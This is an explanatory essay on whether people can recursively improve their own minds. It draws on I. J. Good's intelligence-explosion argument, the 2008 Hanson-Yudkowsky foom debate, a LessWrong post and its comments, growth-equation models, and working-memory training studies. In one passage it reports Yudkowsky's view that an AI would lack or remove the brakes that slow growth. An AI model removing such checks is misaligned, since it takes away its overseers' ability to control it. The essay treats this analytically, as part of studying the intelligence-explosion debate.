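# Can people recursively improve their own minds? The case for and against a human "foom"

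## Where the idea that people could foom came from

A human foom is a hypothetical process of very fast, self-reinforcing growth in the ability of one person or a small group. Someone would train their own thinking, use the better thinking to find better ways of training it, and repeat this until the gains far exceeded those of ordinary learning. The idea began as an analogy with artificial intelligence, where a program or machine would improve itself. D_Malik (2011) argued for it enthusiastically in *Let Your Workers Gather Food*, a post on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

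Self-improvement is recursive when it also raises the ability to make further improvements. A student who found a better way to study, used it to study how people learn, and so found a still better method would be improving recursively. Ordinary practice is iterative self-improvement, which raises a skill but leaves the rate of improvement unchanged. A pianist who plays scales every day gets better at scales, but an hour of practice in the tenth year need not teach more than an hour did in the first. Recursive growth might be explosive or might peter out, depending on how much each gain contributes to the next.

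### Good's machine that designs machines

The idea that people could foom grew out of an argument that was only about machines. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

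A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at machine design, because the definition counts machine design as one of those activities. The definition doesn't establish whether each machine improves on its designer by enough to keep the sequence going.

Good treated the human brain as a source of ideas for designing machines. He wrote in his abstract that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the brain, or of thought, or both, and he offered his own theory, adapted from Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons form working assemblies. But the loop he described improves machines rather than brains, and each turn produces a new machine.

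A person who wants to do the same has to keep their original brain and starts at the human level, while Good's first machine is by definition already above it. Applying his argument to people requires a substitute for machine design, some activity that people can already do and that makes them better at that same activity.

### The word "foom" and the untouched brain

"Foom" imitates the whoosh of something taking off. Economist Robin Hanson and artificial-intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea on a blog in late 2008, and their collected exchange uses the word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. In a post of 12 November 2008, Hanson noted that companies that make tools also use tools. One type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second, and some of these relations form cycles. Loops of improvement are therefore ordinary,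 and a foom needs a loop that is also fast and strong.

In the 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky tried to explain why the loops in Earth's history had not already run away. He distinguished between what a process improves and the process that does the improving. Natural selection produces cats, which are far more complicated than the rule of mutating, recombining and reproducing that made them. Each adaptation makes others possible, but the genes almost never improve natural selection itself. Sexual recombination is a rare exception, and Yudkowsky took the importance that biologists attach to it as a sign of how valuable such changes are.

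He thought human intellectual history followed the same pattern. Discoveries lead to more discoveries, so science accelerates, but the brain that makes them keeps running "untouched in the background". People today have a prefrontal cortex, a temporal cortex and a cerebellum, as the first farmers did.

Yudkowsky accepted that people have improved how they think. He counted writing and science among these improvements and considered them powerful enough to structure the course of history, but he judged their effect on the brain itself "comparatively shallow". He argued that the first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, did not start reasoning by it as a result. He also argued that no existing training in rationality could turn a random person into Albert Einstein, whose difference from other people he put down to a few minor genetic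 quirks. The Einstein example does not rule out large improvements, because a method could make people much faster learners and still produce no Einsteins.

"Untouched" also needs qualifying. Brains have neural plasticity, the capacity to change their connections and responses with experience, and anyone who learns a language or an instrument relies on it. Yudkowsky's point was about architecture, the general arrangement that does the learning, which stays much the same whatever a person learns. The question for a human foom is whether training can improve that architecture or only add to what a person has learned.

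He also held that a loop which really does close on itself ought to look unlike anything in human experience. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which he posted on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued, by the site's own summary, that a process good at developing other processes should "either see it flatline, or FOOM" when someone turns it on itself. Steady progress at a human pace would be wildly unlikely. If he was right, the gradual improvement people get from study and practice suggests that their loop has not closed. (The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has since loosened: the programmer Simon Willison (2026) glosses it as AI systems helping to train their successors.)

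### Better thinking or a better brain

Before D_Malik wrote, a newcomer to LessWrong had noticed that its members discussed both self-improving machines and self-improvement for people at length, but didn't connect the two. The newcomer asked whether people could get better at getting better, whether there was a limit, and whether the idea might just be wordplay. The newcomer suggested starting with akrasia, a philosophical term for failing to do what one has judged best, which LessWrong's members use for procrastination and weak will in general.

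One respondent replied that people already do this to some extent, but that recursion does not guarantee a foom. Diminishing returns can limit the total improvement even if the refinements never stop. If each gain is half the last, for example, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. He also suspected that the brain is already near a local maximum, a design that small adjustments can no longer improve much, so that large gains would require brain-computer interfaces or copying a mind into a computer. He used "intelligence" to mean the part of the mind that does not depend on learned skills, and "thought" to mean the procedures a person consciously runs. He saw plenty of room to improve thought, up to a limit set by intelligence.

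Another participant asked for evidence that anyone had come near such a limit. Socrates was a fine thinker, but he had no modern memory techniques or timed academic competitions. This participant also expected someone who worked on their thinking for twenty hours a week to start benefiting from new technology before reaching hard biological limits. Search engines and mathematical software were already doing some of the mental work.

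A third contributor said that the more mathematics they learned, the faster they could learn more of it, though they were still at a basic level and might soon hit diminishing returns. This is about the most familiar form of the loop. Knowing algebra makes calculus easier because calculus uses algebra. The student's learning rate, meaning how much a person improves per hour of practice on something new, has gone up for mathematics, but the example gives no reason to think the student will learn Portuguese any faster.

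Psychologists call this the difference between near transfer, a gain on tasks similar to the trained one, and far transfer, a gain on tasks unlike it. If someone who practises repeating back strings of digits gets better with strings of letters, that is near transfer; if they also get better at reasoning puzzles, that is far transfer. The digit task draws on working memory, the small store people use to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, as when multiplying 17 by 24 in their heads. The puzzles draw on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge, which is close to what the LessWrong respondent meant by intelligence as opposed to thought. A broad human foom would need some kind of far transfer, because improving one's own mind involves a long series of different and mostly unfamiliar problems, and training that improves only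 similar tasks would help with few of them.

### "Let Your Workers Gather Food"

LessWrong's archive dates D_Malik's post to 24 October 2011 and lists it with 48 comments and 29 points from 43 votes. The title refers to real-time strategy games, in which players build up an empire and try to conquer the others. Workers gather food, wood, stone and gold. Making a worker costs food, so a player can set every worker to gather food, spend it on more workers, and have those gather food too. The player moves workers to other resources and builds an army only after the workforce has multiplied. Experienced players can counter this, for example with a small early raid on an opponent who has only defenceless workers. Winning depends largely on balancing actions that help directly against actions that support other actions.

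D_Malik replaced food with time when he applied the idea to people. Someone who wants to give money to a good cause can spend time earning it, getting better at earning it, or getting better at getting better at earning it. He recommended using time to become better at using time, and predicted "Human go FOOM." His examples were learning to manage a schedule, working on akrasia, finding out how best to learn, and reading LessWrong itself. The discoveries he hoped for included spaced-repetition software, which brings back each item for review at growing intervals, and nootropics, substances people take to sharpen their thinking. Only part of this is cognitive training in the strict sense of repeated mental exercise meant to raise an ability, without drugs, surgery, genetic change or implants.

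He arranged actions in levels, a scheme that also appears in an earlier LessWrong post, "Levels of Action". Level 0 actions achieve a goal directly, and an action at any higher level makes the actions one level down easier or more effective. Low-level work tends to add to what gets done, while high-level work tends to multiply it. For example, riding a horse gets one person somewhere, but inventing an aeroplane cuts travel times for a billion people. He thought levels 1 to 3 were much more useful than level 0, but that level 123 was "pretty useless".

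The post does not address a weakness in the analogy. Each new worker in the game adds a full share of labour, and all the workers gather at once, but a person who learns to schedule well still has only 168 hours in a week, including sleep. Freeing up time can therefore start the loop but cannot sustain it for long. Lasting growth has to come from getting more done in each hour, which depends on the learning rate, or from bringing in other people.

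D_Malik did concede limits, and compared them to limits in the game. Each extra worker in the game costs more than the last, and similarly, people make the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder. He added that as people become saner they also become less typical, so established advice about self-improvement, which suits typical people, fits them less well. He compared the game's population cap to the limits of human knowledge and the built-in limits of "brain hardware", though he believed that a sufficiently capable person could overcome both. He took the early raid that wipes out an undefended economy as a warning to stay grounded, by which he meant that anyone working at one level should do enough work at the level below to justify it.

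One commenter doubted that becoming less typical would cause much trouble, except perhaps socially. The self-improvement research that this commenter knew of was broad but shallow, with few long chains of findings in which an early change could upset everything later. That is reassuring about the risks of becoming less typical, but discouraging for a foom, which needs long chains in which each improvement makes the next one possible.

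D_Malik allowed that, with all these limits, a human foom might fizzle out. Its speed would depend on what he called the rate of compound interest, meaning how much new ability a person gets from the ability they already have. If ability is pulled back toward a set point, as though by a spring, fooming becomes very hard. He believed that fast, slow and spring-like cases all occur in real life for different abilities, but he did not say which abilities fit which case. His intuitive estimate was that taking over the world might be "pushing it a bit", but that far more was possible than anyone had yet achieved.

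His practical advice was plainer. People should put more important things first, record how they spend their time, look at what very capable people do, and sit down with pen and paper to think hard instead of waiting for ideas to arrive. Some of it came from watching himself. When he wrote down his thoughts for a few weeks without memorising them, he found he was having the same thoughts day after day, as if his mind were reset every night. This matters for the loop because gains that vanish overnight cannot compound. Several readers still found little they could act on. One said the suggestions were a couple of levels of abstraction above anything concrete, and another, who felt left hanging, proposed learning how to learn as the obvious first step.

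D_Malik then described what people far along in the process would be like. They would control their thoughts so finely that they wasted no thinking time, and could sit down, enter a trance and produce a brilliant insight in seconds. They would be free of cognitive bias and akrasia (acting against one's better judgment), and could ignore pain at will. They would never sit if they could stand or run, and they would run on a treadmill on one leg while juggling five tennis balls with one hand, reviewing flashcards and listening to an audiobook in French, a language they did not know. He granted that this looked unrealistic, but insisted he was serious in thinking that any average LessWrong reader could achieve it by committing to "this, and only this, for a year".

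The evidence behind that claim was thin. He wrote that he was going through a "miniature human foom", and he was fairly sure that several other members had too, since they had found LessWrong. He reported no measurements of any ability before or after. One commenter had tried the advice to think seriously about goals and found it only moderately effective. The commenter warned that when a new mental programme or drug makes a person very excited, the simplest explanation is that it is good at producing excitement. D_Malik answered that anyone who believed human fooming was possible would be enthusiastic. Another reader replied that someone equally convinced but less giddy should be able to make a better case.

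### Why nobody had foomed

A commenter asked the most damaging question, which was why, if an average reader could do this in a year, nobody they knew had done it, not even the site's top three or four contributors. D_Malik conceded at once that, on reflection, he did not believe the one-year figure, and said ten years seemed reasonable. He said nobody had done it because nobody had committed themselves solely to self-improvement. His standard of commitment was the *sokushinbutsu*, Buddhist monks who mummified themselves through years of starvation diets and were finally sealed alive in a tomb.

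The commenter objected that ten years seemed as arbitrary as one, and was conveniently too long for anyone to test. The commenter also called the appeal to commitment a case of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which a speaker protects a generalisation by declaring that any counterexample was never a proper member of the group. The commenter asked whether "only this" ruled out eating, talking to other people or writing LessWrong posts. Unless D_Malik said what would count as full commitment, he could explain away any failure by saying that the person had not tried hard enough.

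That criticism is sound, and it applies more to the repaired claim than to the original. Someone could have tested the one-year version by choosing a group of readers, a number of hours a week and a set of tests, then looking at the results twelve months later. The later version could have been tested the same way if it had specified the hours, the tests and the size of the gain in advance, but it did not. However, the lack of known fooms counts against the idea only to the extent that people have seriously tried, and neither side knew how many had. The top contributors to a blog are a small sample, and writing many good posts is different from training oneself for years.

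### Four objections

Further down the page, a different commenter gave four reasons for doubting that human beings could foom at all.

1. The brain's mass and inner workings set a mechanical limit. Its plasticity cannot support an exponential increase in the power to process and store information.

2. Finding the best strategy for every level and circumstance has a cost that also grows exponentially, and the calculation has to start again whenever a parameter changes. That is too much work for one lifetime, at least before the Singularity, the point at which machines come to exceed human intelligence.

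3. A person's mental history unfolds deterministically. A mind will change in the direction its owner wants only if it meets the right "mental hack", and the right one is specific to that brain.

4. A maximally efficient life would be extremely boring. The purpose of life should be the most efficient fun, not the most efficiency.

The commenter's own solution was to relieve people of work by letting robots and artificial intelligence do what they do best, which is to be efficient. Only one person replied, disputing only the objection about boredom and conceding that the others might have some merit.

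## When getting better at getting better would run away

One of the four objections to D_Malik's post was that brains cannot support an exponential increase in ability. Before assessing this objection, we should ask whether a human foom needs exponential growth and what would produce such growth.

### The pianist who learns faster

In a LessWrong discussion of self-improving machines, one person gave piano practice as an example of improvement without recursion. Another objected that experienced pianists also sight-read and learn new pieces much faster than beginners. Learning pieces makes someone a better pianist, so the critic counted this as recursive self-improvement and thought it didn't matter that pianists don't set out to achieve it.

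A respondent answered that practising, getting better and practising some more is only iterative improvement, which grows roughly linearly. The respondent coined the term "concentric self-improvement" for the master's faster learning. The master is good at playing, at learning to play, at learning how to learn to play, and so on for a finite number of levels, with each level helping only the one beneath it. Recursive improvement would need a level that also improves itself. The respondent said that concentric improvement grows polynomially (like t², t³ or some higher power of time) and recursive improvement superexponentially, meaning faster than any exponential.

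A pianist who learns 10 pieces a year has learned 10t pieces after t years, which is linear growth. If the rate itself rises steadily by one piece a year, the total becomes 10t + t²/2, which is 150 pieces after ten years instead of 100. If practice at a still higher level makes that yearly increase grow steadily too, the total gains a t³ term. Each level adds one power of t, because adding up a quantity that grows like t² gives one that grows like t³. Any finite number of levels therefore gives polynomial growth, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

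In the simplest case that fits the respondent's definition of recursion, the skill of learning, L, improves itself at a rate proportional to its size, so that dL/dt = kL. This is the equation for compound interest, so L grows exponentially rather than superexponentially.

### Solving the loop

A more general version of the loop covers slower and faster cases as well:

dx/dt = kx^p

Here x is ability, dx/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the overall speed, and p describes how strongly ability feeds back into learning. Doubling a person's ability multiplies their learning rate by 2^p. If p is 0, the rate stays the same; if p is 1/2, it rises by 41 per cent; if p is 1, it doubles; and if p is 2, it quadruples.

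Dividing both sides by x^p and integrating from a starting ability x₀ gives, for every p except 1,

x^(1−p) = x₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

When p is below 1, the right-hand side grows linearly with time, so x grows like t^(1/(1−p)), which is t² for p = 1/2 and t¹⁰ for p = 0.9. When p is exactly 1, the solution is x = x₀e^(kt), which doubles at regular intervals. When p is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks to zero at the finite time 1/((p−1)k·x₀^(p−1)), when x becomes infinite.

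Suppose that everyone starts with an ability of 1 and improves at first by 10 per cent a year (k = 0.1):

| Years | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite at year 10 |
| 50 | 6.00 | 12.25 | 148 | infinite at year 10 |

The curves are hard to tell apart for the first five years, so someone who feels their gains building on each other after a few good years of self-improvement could be on any of them.

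The solution also helps resolve the piano dispute. A closed loop with p at 1/2 grows like t², as does a stack of two levels, and with suitable starting values the two curves are identical. The critic was right that the pianist's gains feed back into learning, which on the definition used here makes the improvement recursive within piano playing, and the respondent was right that the pianist will not foom. These claims are compatible because a recursive loop can have a p well below 1.

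*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the same equation to AI that helps with AI research, and argues that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If ability x grows at the rate x·log(x), for example, it rises as a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential) but stays finite at every date. More importantly for people, real improvement comes in rounds. Someone has to find a better method, learn it and then use it to look for the next. The paper calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that ability can reach infinity only if the rounds shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

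With p at 2 and one round a year, the person in the table reaches about 6.1 in year 10 instead of infinity. By year 15 they are above 16,000, so this would still be a foom by any standard. A person cannot shorten the rounds indefinitely, because they need to practise a new way of studying, sleep, and try it on something before they know whether it works. So a literal singularity is out of reach for people whatever the value of p, and a human foom has to mean exponential or superexponential growth that lasts long enough to matter.

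### What forgetting does to the loop

People lose skills that they don't use. The simplest way to include this is to subtract a loss proportional to ability:

dx/dt = kx^p − d·x

where d is the share of ability that a person loses each year. If p is below 1, the losses grow faster than the gains as ability rises, and at some point they meet. Setting the two terms equal puts that point at x = (k/d)^(1/(1−p)). Below it, practice outpaces forgetting, and above it forgetting outpaces practice, so ability moves towards the same level from either side. This is the spring that D_Malik worried about, and it needs no special mechanism beyond forgetting and a p below 1.

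With k = 0.1 and p = 1/2 again, a person who loses 5 per cent of their ability each year eventually levels off at 4. After fifty years they have reached only 2.9, compared with 12.25 without forgetting. A training programme twice as good (k = 0.2) would raise the final level to 16, but ability would still level off.

The level can also be so high that a person would die long before reaching it. With p at 0.9 and the original k and d, it is 1,024 times the starting ability, but after fifty years the person would be only about 7 times as able as at the start.

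We can keep k fixed even if a self-improver keeps finding better methods, as long as they find them because they have become more able, since p already includes that effect. It makes sense to raise k separately only when the improvement comes from outside, such as from a teacher or new software.

For p at 1, forgetting just lowers the growth rate from k to k − d. For p above 1, it creates a threshold. With p = 2, k = 0.1 and d = 0.15, the threshold is 1.5, so someone who starts at 1.4 declines and someone who starts at 1.6 runs away. If human minds worked like this, a few exceptional people could foom while most people failed to. Billions of people have lived, with very different talents and educations, and nobody is known to have crossed such a threshold. Few of them were trying to, but the lack of any known accidental crossing among so many people is still evidence against a threshold that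 is easy to reach.

### Ten typing classes

Claims that self-improvement compounds often rest on multiplying percentages. In *Levels of Action*, the LessWrong writer alyssavance (2011) used typing classes to illustrate how higher-level work multiplies: if each of ten classes makes someone 20 per cent better, they end up about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰) as good as they were.

The post states that this figure assumes independence, meaning that each class adds its full 20 per cent whatever the student has already learned. If each class instead adds half the percentage of the one before (20, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on), ten classes multiply typing speed by only about 1.46, and ninety more would not change that number to two decimal places.

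A commenter made the same point by taking the example literally. Someone who starts at 20 words a minute and takes 100 such classes should reach 1.6 billion words a minute. The commenter could think of nothing in life that worked this way, and thought such payoffs were roughly logarithmic, with each equal step forward taking several times as much effort as the last. Another reader suggested that separate but complementary skills were a better example. Faster typing helps a programmer or a novelist without using up the gains from learning to program or plot well.

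Gains can keep multiplying for a while, but only across different skills, and only so many skills matter for any one job. The gains also multiply less than they seem to. If a programmer spends a tenth of the day typing, doubling their typing speed frees up only a twentieth of the day. None of this is recursive yet, because typing faster doesn't help anyone get more out of the next typing class. A foom would need something like a course on how to learn, which might help people get more out of the next course if it worked.

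A high stack of levels can also fail at any level. In the post's own example, mathematics helps science, science helps engineering, and engineering raises productivity; if any link fails, the mathematics achieves nothing practical. Elsewhere alyssavance calculates that a plan with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely to succeed, works only about 35 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to someone learning how to learn how to learn, so each extra level makes success less likely even though it raises the possible gain.

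### Flatline or explode

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky began his defense of the flatline-or-foom claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement* with compound interest. Someone who spends the interest on a bond gets richer linearly, while someone who uses it to buy more bonds gets richer exponentially. He thought that if a whole chain of such processes fed back into itself, growth should either fizzle out or explode. Only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would keep it between the two, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

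The loop equation supports part of this. Steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which is why economists call such cases "knife-edge". But any p between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes, and some of the resulting curves look a good deal like progress through a successful human education.

Critics in the same debate raised two other objections. One was that the claim is convincing only if the process contains no negative feedback, an effect that pushes back harder as growth continues. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns. He suggested that governments and bureaucracies slow economies down when times are good, but thought that an AI would lack such brakes or remove them. Whether or not he was right about machines, people have brakes that they can't remove by deciding to. They forget, tire and age, and they have a fixed number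 of waking hours. In the forgetting equation, one such brake is enough to make otherwise endless growth level off when p is below 1.

The other criticism was that an exponential can have any growth rate, so there is no natural line between slow and fast. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds that look moderate to humans are a tiny part of the possible range, so an AI's speed would probably fall outside them. This is a reasonable argument about a machine that may think millions of times faster or slower than people do, but a weak one about a person, whose every round of improvement runs at the speed of human practice.

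Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, replaced the two-way choice with a spectrum of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability one gains by using it to improve thought. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it leads to more than one. By analogy, he described an intelligence "fizzle" when the equivalent number is below 1, a "combustion" just above 1, which resembles ordinary economic growth, and an "explosion" well above 1.

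Someone could benefit enormously from learning how to learn without ever coming close to a foom. If every gain leads directly to a further gain nine tenths as large, the total comes to ten times the original gain.

The reactor also shows why the length of a round matters. Its number was 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If they had all arrived promptly, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same number. Similarly, a person whose rounds of self-improvement take months will improve slowly even if each round yields a little more than the last.

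Yudkowsky expected more of machines than of people because machines could reinvest in bigger brains, faster processing and better basic algorithms, which people have never been able to do. His argument counts against a human foom through cognitive training alone.

### Abilities that help each other grow

So far we have treated ability as one number, but people have many abilities, and a broad human foom would need them to strengthen one another. Psychologists built a model of this process to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The traditional explanation is a single underlying factor, general intelligence, or *g*. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas et al., 2006) showed that no such factor is necessary if abilities help each other grow. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop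 better strategies, which make more efficient use of short-term memory.

They called this mutualism, a term that ecologists use for species that benefit each other. The growth of each ability xᵢ follows the equation

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first term describes ability i growing by itself in an S-shaped curve. Growth speeds up, then slows and stops at a ceiling Kᵢ, which in the model mainly reflects biological limits such as neuronal speed. The second term adds the boost from every other ability, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j boosts ability i. The parameter aᵢ sets how fast ability i grows.

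In their main simulation, each imaginary person had 16 abilities, with ceilings averaging 3 and every M set at 0.05. The ceilings were unrelated to one another, yet across 1,000 such people the finished abilities correlated at close to 0.5, as if a general factor influenced them all. Growth also stopped well above the ceilings. Each ability settles at its own ceiling plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen, so in the average case x = 3 + 0.75x, which gives x = 12, four times what the ability would have reached without help from the others.

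The 0.75 plays the same role as the number in Yudkowsky's reactor. If M rose from 0.05 to about 0.067, the 0.75 would become 1 and the abilities would grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues call that outcome unrealistic and advise modellers to avoid it, and they cite later work in which tiny random disturbances prevent it. They chose values that keep growth finite because human growth is finite, so the model doesn't show that people can't foom.

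In this model, the final levels depend only on the ceilings K and the links M, not on the starting levels or the growth rates a. A course that gives someone a temporary boost, or helps them learn the same things sooner, therefore doesn't change where they end up. For lasting growth, training would have to raise the ceilings or strengthen the links. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) lets the environment as well as genes set the ceilings, so it doesn't rule out higher ones. It also discusses loops that run through other people, such as when a child who is good at basketball gets better coaching and improves further.

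Whether real abilities are linked in this way is less certain. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues gave vocabulary and reasoning tests to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 2017). Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners improved more at vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the results far better than either a single general factor or a model in which only reasoning helps vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation reported the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, whom they tested three times (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, 2019).

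Even taken at face value, this was not runaway growth. Average scores in the older group rose by 0.6 points in reasoning and 0.4 in vocabulary. People who started with higher scores on a test also improved less on that test, whereas a foom would require them to improve more. Kievit and colleagues attributed this partly to people approaching their ceilings and partly to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more typical ones.

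Regression to the mean may also explain the links themselves. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with darts. If a professional and a beginner both score 15 out of 30, the professional has probably had a bad round and the beginner a typical one. The professional will therefore probably "improve" more next time, although neither has learned anything. Vocabulary and reasoning are correlated, so when two people have equal reasoning scores, the one with the larger vocabulary is more likely to have scored below their usual level. Comparing people with equal starting scores, as the 2017 analysis did, can therefore produce a link where none exists. When Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the data without adjusting for starting scores, vocabulary and reasoning had hardly any effect on each other's growth.

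The reanalysis does not prove that the abilities are unconnected. Mutualism predicts that growth depends on a person's own starting level as well as on their other abilities, so leaving the starting level out is also debatable. But the evidence for the links depends heavily on whether it is included, and the study of younger children used the same family of models. The same problem has come up since. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to them. Depending on the model, the effects were positive, negative or absent, and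 a model with no direct effects fitted very well.

Researchers in all of these studies observed children and young people as they developed, without intervening. To find out whether improving one ability improves another, someone has to train one and measure the other.

### Measuring far transfer and the learning rate

Far transfer corresponds to the links M. In the 2006 simulation, if training permanently raised the ceiling of one ability by 1 point, that ability would rise by 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. So even in a mind three quarters of the way to running away, each untrained ability would gain only a sixth as much as the trained one. An experiment that tests a single untrained ability in a small group could easily miss a gain that small. A better experiment would test many abilities and retest them months later, because in the model a gain fades unless the training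 has changed a ceiling or a link.

The value of p describes how the learning rate changes with ability. If training makes someone 20 per cent more able and they then learn 10 per cent faster, p is about 0.5; if they learn 20 per cent faster, it is 1. The result depends on the scale used to measure ability. One participant in the 2008 debate observed that chess players' ratings rise roughly in a straight line with training, which suggests that p is 0. But ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If ability is measured by those odds instead, the same steady progress is exponential and p is 1. Intelligence test scores have a similar problem, since they mostly record where someone ranks among other people.

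It is safer to measure learning in hours. Experimenters could teach people a series of unfamiliar skills of similar difficulty, such as a card game, a simple programming language and a musical notation, and record how long each person takes to reach a set standard. Varying the order between people would cancel out differences in difficulty. A comparison group would spend the same time on ordinary practice, in case people get quicker merely from being tested. If those trained in how to learn needed 100 hours for the first skill, 80 for the next and 64 for the one after that, their learning rate would be compounding. If they needed 100, 80, 76 and 75, the training would have given them a useful one-time improvement that didn't compound.

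## What training and schooling experiments show about general ability

If a daily exercise could raise someone's general ability, the first round of a human foom would be easy. Psychologists have tested many exercises that might do this, concentrating on working memory because people who can hold more in mind also tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence.

### The dual n-back

In an n-back task, a program presents items one at a time, and the player signals whenever the current item matches the one n turns earlier. In 2-back with letters, the sequence A, S, A calls for a signal on the second A, while A, S, S does not. The dual version runs two sequences at once. The writer Gwern explains a popular form of it in the *Dual n-Back FAQ*. On each turn a block appears in one of nine squares while a voice speaks a letter, and the player judges the square and the letter separately. Five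 turns of dual 2-back might go like this:

| Turn | Square | Letter | Compare with | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | C | – | – |
| 2 | centre | K | – | – |
| 3 | top left | H | turn 1 | square matches |
| 4 | centre | K | turn 2 | both match |
| 5 | bottom right | H | turn 3 | letter matches |

In dual 2-back, the player compares each turn's square and letter with those from two turns earlier, so after turn 5 the player can forget the first three turns but still needs the last two. Gwern counts six things to keep in mind at once, a square and a letter for each of three turns. Estimates of how many items people can hold in mind range from about four to about seven, so the task is near the limit. In the training version, the program adjusts n, the number of turns the player must look back, to the player's performance, so the task stays hard as the player improves.

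Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017), in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, describe one theory of why working memory training could improve reasoning. On this theory, remembering and reasoning draw on the same limited supply of attention, which limits both how many items a person can hold in memory and how many relations between items they can consider together. Training that raised the limit would help with both.

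Working memory and fluid intelligence are correlated, but that doesn't guarantee that training one will improve the other. In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) estimate that the two share about half of their variation between people. Because the other half isn't shared, someone's working memory could improve without any effect on their reasoning.

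### The 2008 study

Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that dual n-back training raised young adults' scores on reasoning tests quite unlike the training task, and that more training brought more improvement. Earlier researchers had mostly failed to get such transfer, so the result attracted a lot of attention, and companies added the dual n-back to their brain-training programs.

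The evidence was weaker than the headline result suggested. As Redick and colleagues point out, the main graph combined four small studies, in which people trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 sessions of about half an hour. Some groups had only seven or eight members. The 8-session groups took a different reasoning test from the rest, and the 19-session groups had 20 minutes for theirs, while the 12- and 17-session groups had 10. The studies therefore differed in more than the amount of training, which undermines the claim that gains grew with practice. Analysed separately, the 8- and 12-session studies showed no significant transfer. The 17-session study was the only one in which the trained and untrained groups started with similar scores and then clearly diverged.

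A 2010 follow-up by Jaeggi's team used larger groups and gave everyone two reasoning tests. People who had trained on the dual n-back improved by 0.98 standard deviations on one test, compared with 0.10 for the control group. On the other, they improved by 0.49, compared with 0.29 for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Both tests consist of the same kind of visual puzzle, so if the training had raised fluid intelligence itself, the trained group should have clearly outgained the control group on both.

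### Why the control group needs something to do

Most of these comparisons used a passive control group, whose members took the tests twice without any training in between. This controls for the improvement that comes from having seen a test before, but not for differences in effort. People who have spent weeks on a demanding program, expect it to have worked, and want to do well for researchers they have come to know may try harder on the second test without being any more able.

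An active control group gets an equally demanding task that shouldn't affect the ability in question. Redick and colleagues chose visual search, in which people hunt for a target among distractors, because studies of more than 500 people had found no relation between visual search and working memory capacity. The search task got harder as people improved, just as the n-back did. Participants did 20 sessions of n-back, 20 sessions of search, or no training. All took seventeen tests of reasoning, multitasking, memory, knowledge and speed before, during and after the training period. Both trained groups got better at their own task, but the n-back group gained no advantage on any of the tests.

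Clark and colleagues got the same result with 76 adults who, for six weeks, trained at home on memory games, trained at home on speed games, or did not train. The three groups started with similar motivation and expectations of improvement, and the memory group did no better than the others on any untrained test.

However, groups of about 25 can't rule out a small benefit. An experiment with 20 people in each group has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least around 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people in each group, and hardly any training study has been that large.

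### The argument over the averages

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it can detect effects too small for any one of them to detect. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au and colleagues, 2015) pooled 20 n-back studies and found an average gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation in IQ is 15 points, so this gain would equal 3.6 points if it carried over fully to IQ.

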